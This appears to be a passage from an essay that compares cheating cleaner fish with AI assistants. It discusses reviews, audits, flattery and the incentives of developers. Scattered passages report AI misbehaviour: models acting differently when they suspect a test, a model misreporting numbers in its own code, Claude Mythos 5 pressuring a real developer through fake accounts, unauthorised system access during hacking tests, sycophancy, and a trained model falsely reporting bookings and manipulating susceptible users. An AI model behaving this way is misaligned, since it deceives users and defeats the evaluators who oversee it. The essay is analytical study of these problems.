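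Reviews at least collect good experiences as well as bad ones. They work reasonably well in online marketplaces, where buyers often deal with a seller only once. *Coevolution of trustful buyers and cooperative sellers in the trust game* (Masuda and Nakamura, 2011) models such a market. A seller gains *r* (between 0 and 1) from an honest sale and 1 from taking the money and sending nothing. A share θ of buyers rate sellers accurately, and the rest give everyone a good rating. Every buyer can see a seller's latest rating.

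If nobody makes mistakes, and every buyer either ignores ratings or refuses badly rated sellers, their equations imply that honesty pays when the share of buyers who refuse exceeds

(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r* + *r*θ).

For example, let *r* be 0.8. If half of all buyers rate accurately, honesty is more profitable than cheating once a third of buyers refuse badly rated sellers, even if the rest ignore the ratings. If only one buyer in ten rates accurately, 71% must refuse badly rated sellers, because a cheat's next customer will usually restore its good rating.

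Assistants are probably closer to the second case, since users often can't judge the answers they are rating. If no user can detect a particular kind of cheating, θ is zero for that kind and reviews can't discourage it, however many people read them.

Masuda and Nakamura also found that the same market can settle into a second stable state, in which sellers cheat and buyers stay away. That seems unlikely for assistants as long as most of their answers are useful. The more likely failure is that people keep using an assistant that cheats them in ways nobody rates.

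### Models that recognise a test

Specialists can detect things that users can't, by running the same carefully designed test on many assistants. But developers can prepare for a published test, and some tune their models for public rankings. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, much as a cleaner does when it sees a bream in the next tank.

Models now often suspect that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

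This figure alone doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use. A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that suspected a test just as often in ordinary conversations would have no way to behave well only during tests. To find out, evaluators would need to measure how often the same model suspects a test when serving real users.

They would also need to know whether the suspicion changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to find out. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity to review transcripts of its behaviour in tests, and another model scored the evidence. Awareness of being tested seemed to shape a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema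 complains that Anthropic said little or nothing about whether those choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, peralice told the models in an opening line that the task was part of a benchmark measuring the behaviour of agents. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without that line and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

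The drop for Fable 5.2 looks very much like an audience effect, but the added line may also have hinted that shortcuts were unwelcome. The results come from one task, and peralice calls them tentative. A useful check would be to add a line that discourages shortcuts without mentioning a test. If the drop were just as large, the model might only be following hints.

A low cheating rate can mislead even without such a line. On peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs, far less than any other model. Some of the runs marked as cheating looked honest until peralice noticed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

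### When a test seems harmless

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse, which has no obvious parallel in cleaner fish. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve harmful code.

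*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent results in models from other developers.

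A model that suspects it is being tested may therefore behave better than usual because it expects someone to judge its conduct, or worse because it thinks the people in the test are imaginary. This makes a newer model's good results hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

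Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nothing was real. This seems right, because a model that can wrongly decide that real people are simulated could make the same mistake outside a test. Good behaviour in an obvious test deserves less weight. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its safety case the possibility that models are aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

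Evaluators could disguise their tests as ordinary requests, like users who test an assistant with private questions. This should be fairly easy to do with assistants that give advice. It is harder with agents that work for hours with a company's files, because the tester has to invent a convincing company.

Auditors can also check a random sample of real conversations afterwards, with users' permission. No model can recognise such a check in advance, because the sampled conversations look like any others when they take place. The sample can be small if the penalty is large. If cheating earns a developer $2 per conversation and auditors check one conversation in 10,000, the condition *pV* > *g* requires a penalty of more than $20,000 per case found. If auditors recognise only half of the cheating they look at, the penalty must exceed $40,000.

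### Can auditors replace watching clients?

A waiting client watches the cleaner for its own benefit, so it needs no other incentive, and it can penalize cheating itself by staying away. An auditor who is not a customer doesn't benefit in this way and can't penalize an AI assistant by leaving, so it needs someone else to act on what it finds. That could be a user who leaves, a regulator with the power to block a release, or a developer that wants to fix the fault.

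An auditor has one large advantage over a client because it can see internal records that no user will ever see. But the developer usually decides how much access to give and what the auditor may publish.

The most informative recent example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR published its assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and not because of their training or the safeguards around them.

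The outside reviewers also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have reached that conclusion, so the review added information even though it agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict.

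The terms of the review were less reassuring. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. That counts in Anthropic's favour, but even a published review is less valuable if the developer could have suppressed it, because the public might never have learned of a harsher one.

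METR got better terms for its next assessment, which looked at how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It saw extensive internal data and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

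That may well be a good reason, but outsiders can't check it. They have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, and METR says much of it was open to several interpretations. A client that sees a jolt doesn't have to rely on anyone else's judgement. Still, readers are much better off knowing that important evidence is missing than thinking they have seen it all.

An audit can also expose problems before the auditor has found anything. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of its hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company discovered that its search had missed some transcripts, which included a fourth incident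 from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Preparing records for an outsider, METR, made Anthropic go through them again, and it found a mistake it had overlooked when working alone. This doesn't prove that Anthropic would have missed the fourth incident without METR.

All this work concerns severe risks, so users learn little from it about whether an assistant flatters them or favours a sponsor. A developer could pass all these reviews and still sell recommendations. Auditors can discourage everyday cheating only if someone asks them to look for it.

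### Who pays the auditor?

AI companies plan to bring in more outside auditors. In September 2026, developers signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after that deadline.

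If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions, and those firms often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

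The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. But all of the changes could be copied for AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, which would assign auditors and pay for a second team to recheck some of the results. This would be harder than measuring smoke, because few people have the skills to audit an advanced model, and many of them have worked for a developer or might like to.

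Governments can also test models themselves. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that the institute tests leading models before and after release and works with their developers to strengthen safeguards. Taxpayers fund the institute, so it doesn't need developers as customers, but it does need their cooperation to see models before release, which could make it reluctant to embarrass them. If it reports a fault privately and the developer fixes it, users benefit from the repair but don't learn which developer had been careless.

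Large customers might be the closest match to the watching client. A group of hospitals or banks could hire an auditor to test an assistant before they bought it, and choose a different assistant if the results were bad. They would want accurate findings because they would rely on the assistant themselves. But they would mostly look for the faults that matter to them, and might not share the results.

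### Findings that arrive in time

A client that watches a cleaner acts on what it saw within seconds, before the cleaner has changed. Audits of AI models are much slower. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5 and assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A warning about the models a company had almost four months earlier is a poor guide to the models it has now. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 within a week of the review.

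An audit can fail to deter a developer if auditors publish their findings too late. As an invented example, suppose a fault raises a developer's revenue by 1%. Auditors have a 50% chance of finding it, and the developer loses 4% of its revenue if they publish while the faulty version is still in use. If they publish in time in 40% of the cases where they find the fault, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 4%, or 0.8%, so the developer still profits from it. If they always publish in time, the expected loss is 2%, which is more than the developer gains.

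Late findings still have some value, because a company's reputation can outlast a model. People who learn that a developer's last assistant favoured sponsors may distrust the next one, often rightly, since the new assistant may come from the same data and methods. But an old reputation can also mislead, because a developer that was honest last year may keep its good name for months after its assistant gets worse.

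Auditors can test for flattery and sponsored steering faster than for catastrophic risks, because they don't need the developer's permission. They can open ordinary accounts, ask ordinary questions every week and publish the results within days, and the developer can't redact anything. These tests can't reveal why an assistant favours a certain hotel, but a traveller who knows that it does can book elsewhere.

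## Massage, flattery and selective honesty

Most of the controls described so far depend on how a client reacts to a bite, and a cleaner can soften that reaction. It hovers above the client with its head pointing away and rubs the client's back with its pelvic and pectoral fins. Biologists call this tactile stimulation, and it works much like a massage. The cleaner can't feed while doing it.

### Clients that were about to leave

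Bshary and Würth (2001), in *Cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus manipulate client reef fish by providing tactile stimulation*, watched 12 cleaners on Egyptian reefs for a total of 112 hours. They compared how clients responded when a cleaner massaged them and when it started to inspect them without a massage. Massage was better at stopping a client that was swimming past in 12 of the 13 species where the two methods gave different results, and better at holding a client that had begun to leave in 26 of 27.

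Massage also helped cleaners continue a visit after a client jolted. In 12 of 14 species, a client that swam off after a bite was more likely to stop if the cleaner massaged it than if the cleaner kept inspecting it. In all 11 species observed, when a client chased the cleaner, the visit was more likely to resume if the cleaner massaged the client than if the cleaner fled. The cleaners chose when to use massage, so they may have used it mostly on clients that were half willing to stay, but the pattern was very consistent across species.

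If a visit had ended in a chase, the cleaner was more likely than usual to massage the client the next time they met, even when more than a minute had passed. Bshary and Würth call this reconciliation, the term primatologists use for friendly contact soon after a fight. Cleaners were more likely to do this with larger clients, which carry more food.

Massage therefore weakens both of the client's main defences, which are swimming away and chasing the cleaner. If massage stops a bitten client from leaving, the cleaner keeps its meal, and if it ends a chase early, the cleaner receives less punishment.

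Predators received the most massage while they were holding still and needed no persuading. Bshary and Würth suggest that this keeps a dangerous client calm, though they did not test whether it makes an attack less likely. Visiting clients received no more massage than residents, so cleaners don't seem to use it to win clients from rival stations.

### What the client gains

If massage only tricked clients into staying, natural selection should favour clients that ignore it. Soares, Oliveira and colleagues (2011), in *Tactile stimulation lowers stress in fish*, tested whether clients benefit from touch alone. They gave captive surgeonfish a model cleaner with a soft brush on its belly for two hours a day over ten days. The model moved back and forth for some fish, so they could rub against it, and stayed still for others. They then put half the fish in a bucket of shallow water for 30 minutes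 and measured cortisol, a stress hormone.

Fish with a moving model had less cortisol, whether or not they had been in the bucket (P = 0.04). Among the five stressed fish with moving models, those that spent longer rubbing against the model had less cortisol.

The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only 27 fish. The researchers also left out two fish that never learned to approach the moving model. If those two were the most nervous, leaving them out would have made touch look more calming than it was. The moving model may also have been a welcome distraction for a fish alone in a bare tank.

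Soares and colleagues suggest that massage may compensate a client for lost mucus, especially if the client has few parasites to remove. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that the calmer fish live longer or breed more. Clients also come for reasons other than touch. Ros et al. (2010) cite an experiment showing that parasites make thicklip wrasses visit cleaners.

Massage can thus benefit a client and still lead it to accept worse service. If the client stays for the massage, the harm from losing mucus may outweigh the benefit.

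### Five cleaners that bit

Most cleaners are fairly honest most of the time, but a few are not. In 1999, a researcher at Ras Mohammed watched 47 adult cleaners for ten minutes each and picked out five whose visitor clients jolted unusually often. The researcher then watched these "biting cleaners" for three hours each and 11 normal ones for four hours each.

Visitors jolted 13 to 21 times per 100 seconds with the biting cleaners and two or three times with the normal ones. Large residents also jolted more with the biting cleaners, but small residents did not. The biting cleaners gave small residents only a massage in about half of their visits, compared with 4% to 20% of visits for normal cleaners.

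The massage seems to be bait for clients that are watching, as a small resident offers little food. After a visit of pure massage, the biting cleaner's next visit ended with a jolt 70% of the time, compared with the 55% expected by chance. Massages did not follow jolts more often than expected by chance, so the cleaners weren't just reconciling with the nearest fish after a conflict.

Biologists call this tactical deception, meaning that an animal uses a signal outside its normal setting and another animal is worse off for responding to it. The term doesn't imply intent, since a cleaner could learn by trial and error that massaging small fish attracts large ones.

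The evidence for the bait explanation is weak. It comes from only five cleaners, and the researcher came up with part of the explanation after seeing the data. The 70% figure pools 87 visits from those five fish as if each visit were independent. A cleaner also doesn't eat while giving a massage, so it may bite the next client because it is hungrier.

The most important gap is that nobody recorded whether larger clients were nearby during the massages, as Bshary and D'Souza acknowledge in *Cooperation in communication networks* (2005). They doubt that cleaners could time a massage for an audience, because visitors rarely wait. Cleaners might still benefit from massaging small clients regularly, whoever is watching.

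### Temporary cheats

Biting seems to be a phase. Bshary and D'Souza knew of seven biting cleaners, all female, and followed one for six weeks. She cheated visitors most around two full moons, when she was spawning, and very little after her mate disappeared. Females need extra food to make eggs, and they also need to grow if they are to become males later.

A second female kept biting clients after spawning, but did so more at her mate's station than at her own. The clients she drove away there were mostly his loss. The mate of one of the two females often followed a client she had bitten and massaged it. The other female's mate never did this, but repeatedly kept her away from clients.

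In *Cortisol mediates cleaner wrasse switch from cooperation to cheating and tactical deception* (2014), Soares, Cardoso and colleagues tried to produce the biting pattern experimentally. Cortisol rises when an animal needs more energy, so they injected eight wild females with it and another eight with salt water, then filmed each fish for 45 minutes. The cortisol group massaged small clients in a larger share of visits, and their large clients jolted more often. A third group, injected with a drug that blocks cortisol's effects, massaged large clients more and did not bite them more than the salt-water group did.

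This is better evidence than the reef observations, because the researchers decided which fish got the hormone, but a later experiment complicates it. *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* describes the same injections in 36 females from two reefs, one with many clients and cleaners and one with few. On the busy reef, cortisol again led to more massage for small clients, though the difference between the reefs was only just significant. Large clients jolted more than small ones, but mainly because the cleaners bit the small ones less. Large clients weren't significantly worse off than those of cleaners injected with salt water.

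On the quiet reef, cortisol made cleaners bite clients more, especially small ones, so hunger alone doesn't produce the selective pattern. Cleaners may have to learn it on reefs where other clients are often watching, but with only two reefs compared, other differences between them could explain the result.

In both experiments, needy cleaners from busy reefs were kinder to small clients. The experiments differ on whether this harmed large clients. If it didn't, the massage would be advertising rather than deception.

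### A model in which kindness pays for biting

In *Indirect reciprocity in asymmetric interactions*, Johnstone and Bshary (2007) worked out when a cleaner could gain more than it loses from occasional kindness in this way. In their model, a cleaner meets a new client each round and either helps or harms it. Harming the client gains the cleaner a large amount, *x*₁, when its temptation is high, perhaps because it is hungry, and a smaller amount, *x*₂, when its temptation is low. It loses *y* by helping. Between rounds, its temptation switches with probability *s*. The next client sees a harmful act with probability *e* and, if it does, stays away.

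If the switching probability is the same in both directions, the cleaner does best to help when temptation is low and harm when it is high, provided that

*x*₁ > {[1 + (1 − *s*)*e*]*x*₂ + (1 + *e*)[1 + (1 − 2*s*)*e*]*y*} / (*se*).

For example, let *s* be 0.4, *e* 0.75, *x*₂ 1 and *y* 0.5. Selective kindness then pays if *x*₁ is above about 8.2. With *x*₁ at 10, the cleaner's options compare as follows:

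| What the cleaner does | Clients that approach | Cleaner's average gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always harms | 57% | 3.14 |
| Harms only when temptation is high | 74% | 3.25 |
| Always helps | 100% | −0.50 |

The cleaner gains nothing directly from helping. It helps in order to keep clients coming until biting is worth more.

Clients must also do better by acting on what they see than by ignoring it. In this example, they do if a client loses between 0.67 and 1.15 times as much from a harmful visit as it gains from a helpful one. Below that range, clients would approach even a cleaner they had just seen biting, and above it they would avoid every cleaner. When the loss and gain are equal, a client that saw nothing bad still suffers harm in 47% of its visits and comes out only slightly ahead.

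A good record is therefore informative but not very reassuring. Masuda and Nakamura contrast this with their own model of online sellers, in which an honest seller keeps a good reputation and doesn't need to exploit anyone later.

Johnstone and Bshary point out that a cleaner would behave this way without foresight if it were kind when full and bit when hungry. They compare this to domestic cockerels, which call hens to food but sometimes call when there is none and mate with the hens that come. But hunger can hardly change fast enough to explain how a biting cleaner can massage one client and bite the next. The difference in value between small and large clients probably matters more.

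The model also omits real cleaners' option to do nothing. A cleaner that ignores a small client avoids the effort of massaging it and still isn't seen to bite. Massage is therefore worthwhile only if clients prefer a cleaner they see interacting peacefully to one they see idle. Observations of arriving clients suggest that they do, but the model doesn't include this preference.

### Flattery as massage

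The closest thing to massage in an AI assistant is sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. A cleaner can use massage to keep a client it has bitten, and an assistant may keep a user by apologising warmly after a mistake, whether or not its next answer is any better.

Warmth can also help people. Someone frightened by a diagnosis may understand a true answer better if it is given kindly. Warmth becomes a problem when approval replaces the true answer. Unlike a cleaner, which can't massage and bite at the same time, an assistant can please and mislead a user in a single sentence. A cleaner also gives up food when it massages, whereas flattery costs the developer no more than criticism does.

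Myra Cheng and colleagues studied the effects of AI flattery in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, released in October 2025 and published in *Science* in 2026. They first gave 11 leading models requests for personal advice. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did. Some requests came from a Reddit forum where writers describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer about half the time.

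The researchers then ran experiments with about 2,400 people. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model that either tended to take their side or did not. Those who talked to the agreeable model were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Some may have been right, but participants were assigned to models at random, so the models caused the difference between the groups.

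The participants preferred the model that had this effect on them. They rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also judged the two models equally objective, so they apparently didn't notice the flattery. Making the agreeable answers more neutral in tone didn't weaken the effect, which suggests that people responded to being told they were right rather than to the friendly wording.

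The experiments measured intentions after a short exchange, but people may tire of constant agreement over months. The experiments also don't show how often a developer's training or testing would select the more agreeable version. The best evidence on that question is a case in which a developer's training or testing did select it.

### The update that users liked too much

That case is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

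The update had passed the usual checks. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI launched it because users had rated it favourably in live comparisons. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that several changes, including better use of feedback and of the assistant's memory, had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to make the model sycophantic.

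In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A week-long test of a clingy companion app is also too short to show how people's use changes over time.

Users' complaints led to the withdrawal, which shows that people can notice and dislike flattery when it is heavy enough. But this version had already done better in live comparisons, and individual ratings had not revealed the problem that users were publicly mocking within days. A slightly milder version might have stayed in use because fewer people would have noticed the flattery.

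The protests that led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for subscribers later that year support this, because the users wanted the earlier, milder version back. VentureBeat reports that they organised under #Keep4o and valued the model's conversational tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency, both for everyday tasks and for personal support.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said that some subscribers had wanted the model back because they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and liked its warmth. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate the model for themselves.

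These users were few. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That may understate the model's appeal, because only subscribers could choose it. If one user in 20 subscribed, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

Some users wanted the old model because it suited their work. But OpenAI couldn't easily tell them from users who wanted it because it agreed with them, since both groups protested and cancelled their subscriptions.

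OpenAI eventually retired the model, which shows that a developer can resist such pressure, though the company waited until few people were using the model.

### When the cheated customer stays

A client fish may enjoy the massage that follows a bite, but it never prefers the bite itself, which makes it jolt, and its reaction leaves the cleaner worse off. A flattered user, by contrast, may enjoy the flattery that harms them, rate it highly and come back for more. Partner control then works in reverse, because the user rewards cheating and punishes honesty.

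A more flattering assistant can earn its developer more money even if some users see through the flattery and leave. Suppose, as an invented example, that it makes five users in 100 leave, and that each would have brought in another $100. The developer loses $500. If the other 95 use the assistant more and bring in an extra $6 each, the developer gains $570, which more than covers the loss. If they bring in only $5 extra each, the gain is $475, and the honest version earns more.

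Competition can make this worse. A developer whose assistant tells people they were wrong may lose some of them to a rival whose assistant doesn't, and the easier it is to switch, the faster they leave. Easy switching penalizes honesty here, whereas among cleaner fish it penalizes biting, because a bitten parrotfish can go to another cleaner.

This applies only to cheating that users like. Users dislike padded bills and broken programs, so unhappy customers still push developers to fix these faults. Some users also want blunt advice, especially at work, where flattery can cost them money. For example, a company that asks an assistant to check a contract wants to know about any bad clauses.

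To test whether people prefer flattery or are deceived by it, researchers could show them both answers to their question, explain what the flattering one left out, and ask which assistant they would like from then on. If most still chose the flattering assistant, the case for calling its flattery cheating would be weaker, but if they changed their minds, their original ratings would be a poor guide to what they wanted.

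### Cheating only those who reward it

An assistant may not flatter everyone equally. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the 2025 paper on the experiment by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues mentioned earlier, shows how training can produce an assistant that manipulates some users and not others.

The researchers started with a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had it give simulated users emotional support, book tickets for them, advise them on risky choices and answer their political questions. Other models played the users and rated each conversation. The researchers then trained the assistant to respond more as it had in the highly rated conversations and less as it had in the poorly rated ones, and repeated the process.

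The assistant learned to do whatever raised its ratings. As a booking agent, it told users that failed bookings had succeeded, because they rated it before finding out. As an adviser, it encouraged harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement. When only a few users rewarded this, it identified them from clues in their descriptions or messages.

The trained models manipulated the people most likely to approve, who may also be the least able to cope with bad advice. The biting cleaners were selective too, but they chose the clients that carried the most food.

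Selective cheating is hard to find by sampling. If an assistant manipulates 2% of its users, a tester who opens 50 accounts resembling a random sample of users has a 36% chance of seeing no manipulation. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 149 accounts, even if the tester recognises every case. In the experiment, standard sycophancy tests also largely missed the problem, because their questions didn't look as if they came from a susceptible user.

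The researchers tried using another model to remove manipulative conversations from the training data, and mixing in examples of safe behaviour. Both helped in some cases, but sometimes the assistant turned to subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

The simulated users made the task easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers had written each user's weaknesses into the user's description. Real people reveal their weaknesses less clearly, and many never rate anything. But an assistant with months of notes about a person may have better clues than the experiment provided. Asking for ratings a week later would catch the failed booking, but it would do little for someone who still believes the bad advice was good.

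### A version for the judges

Developers can also be selective about which model they show to observers. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

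Publishing the best of many scores misleads people even if nobody tampers with a model. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and luck shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. The ranking's organisers disputed parts of the analysis. They said that any developer could test privately, and that doing so helps developers find out what people like.

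People's preferences are part of the problem, because visitors vote after reading one or two answers and may favour the more pleasing one. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place in the rankings. Meta's public version ranked far lower once the organisers tested it.

Someone who chose Llama 4 because of that ranking was much like a large client that sees a cleaner massaging a small one. The good service was real, but it was not offered to the observer.

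Clients may have a partial defence against this. In preliminary data from Bshary and D'Souza, arriving clients were more likely to invite inspection when the cleaner was serving a visitor than when it was serving a small resident. Perhaps they give less weight to kindness that requires little sacrifice from the cleaner, although the researchers had not yet tested this properly. People who rely on rankings could similarly count only scores for the version they can use, on questions like their own.

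## Partners with little wish to cheat

Clients need their defences against the bluestreak because it prefers mucus to most of the parasites it eats. Cleaning gobies, small Caribbean fish of the genus *Elacatinus*, evolved cleaning independently and seem to prefer parasites to mucus. If clients defend themselves only against cleaners that are tempted to cheat, the gobies' clients should defend themselves much less.

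In *Caribbean Cleaning Gobies Prefer Client Ectoparasites Over Mucus* (2010), Soares, Côté and colleagues offered gobies plates that held four parasites, two dabs of parrotfish mucus and two of boiled flour. Thirteen gobies each fed from these plates twice. They showed no preference in their first two choices, but over the first four they ate significantly more parasites than mucus or flour, even after the researchers allowed for the larger number of parasites on offer. They took mucus no more often than flour.

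The comparison with wrasses is inexact because the goby plates held both gnathiids and parasitic copepods, which the researchers counted together. The gobies may have liked mainly the copepods.

Gobies also eat some mucus and scales in the wild, and they eat more scales where clients carry fewer parasites. Soares and colleagues suggest that a goby starts each visit on parasites and turns to the client's skin when the parasites run low. The first bite of skin would then be a sign that the client is nearly clean and has little reason to stay.

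### Clients that leave but do not chase

For *The cleaning goby mutualism* (2008), Soares, Côté and colleagues followed 330 client fish of 12 species in Barbados for a total of 177 hours. The clients jolted in 41% of cleaning visits but never chased the goby. After a jolt, 93% left at once, and clients with several stations in range were no more likely to leave than those with few. The gobies never massaged their clients.

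The fish also showed no clear sign of partner switching. Those with a wide choice of stations returned to the same goby 39% of the time after a good visit and 31% after a bad one. For those with little choice, the figures were 50% and 33%. Both groups returned less often after a bad visit, as partner switching would predict, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study could easily have missed a drop of 20 percentage points, but not one as large as the Egyptian parrotfish showed.

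A client that leaves at once could still penalize the goby by ending its meal, but the goby loses little if it bites only when parasites have run low.

The two cleaners also serve different clients, which might explain the contrast. *Indo-Pacific parrotfish exert partner choice in interactions with cleanerfish* (Soares, Cardoso and colleagues, 2013) therefore compared only parrotfish, with about 30 fish from each of 12 species.

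| Measure | Five Red Sea species, with cleaner wrasses | Seven Barbados species, with cleaning gobies |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to a cleaning station | About one every 8 minutes | About one every 20 minutes |
| Time under inspection | Significantly longer (P = 0.03) | Shorter |
| Visits with massage | Some | None |
| Jolts per 100 seconds of inspection | 14.5 | 20.3 (difference not significant) |
| Return to the same cleaner | More likely after a good visit than a bad one (P = 0.02) | Equally likely after either (P = 0.99) |

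This supports the idea that partner switching occurs where cleaners are tempted to cheat, although the Barbados half of the comparison probably reuses observations from the earlier study. More surprisingly, gobies caused at least as many jolts as wrasses did, despite having less reason to cheat. Soares and colleagues suggest that fish in Barbados carry so few parasites that gobies often have to eat something else, while wrasses in the Red Sea find enough parasites to make restraint worthwhile. If so, a preference for eating parasites produces good service only when there are enough of them.

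Something other than low temptation may also explain why goby clients don't switch. Long-nosed parrotfish stop avoiding a wrasse that bit them if more than five minutes pass before their next inspection, and parrotfish in Barbados typically wait 20 minutes, so they may forget a bite before they return. A goby is also about a third of the length of a wrasse, so its bites may do too little harm to be worth avoiding. Looking only at goby clients that return within five minutes would test the memory explanation. If they still ignore how the last visit ended, forgetting is probably not the reason.

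### A shrimp that treats everyone alike

Pederson's cleaner shrimp lives among the tentacles of Caribbean sea anemones. *Lack of strategic service provisioning by Pederson's cleaner shrimp* is based on video from cameras left beside anemones on three reefs in the Gulf of Honduras, which recorded 1,028 cleaning visits with 855 jolts. The shrimps did not reliably treat predators better than other clients, and groups of shrimps did not reliably serve clients better than single shrimps did. In two of the four analyses, groups seemed to cause more jolts in predators, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

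No client attacked a shrimp, and at most 27% of jolts could have ended the visit. One lizardfish jolted 56 times in a visit of more than 13 minutes.

A closely related shrimp in the Indo-Pacific does give predators better service, so the difference from the wrasse isn't a general one between shrimps and fish. Nobody has tested whether Pederson's shrimp prefers parasites to mucus. It walks on its clients as it cleans, so some of their jolts may be reactions to its feet. Its eyesight is poor, so it may be unable to tell a predator from a parrotfish. Pederson's shrimp is evidence that cleaning can persist without the wrasse's controls, but not that low temptation makes this possible.

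### Cleaners with something else to eat

A client can punish a cheat by leaving only if the cheat needs the client. Suppose a client still carries parasites worth 5 units of food, a bite of mucus is worth 3, and a bitten client always leaves. A cleaner with no other food gets more by eating the parasites than by biting. But if it could get 4 units from another source in the time it would take to eat the parasites, biting would bring it 7 units and honest cleaning only 5.

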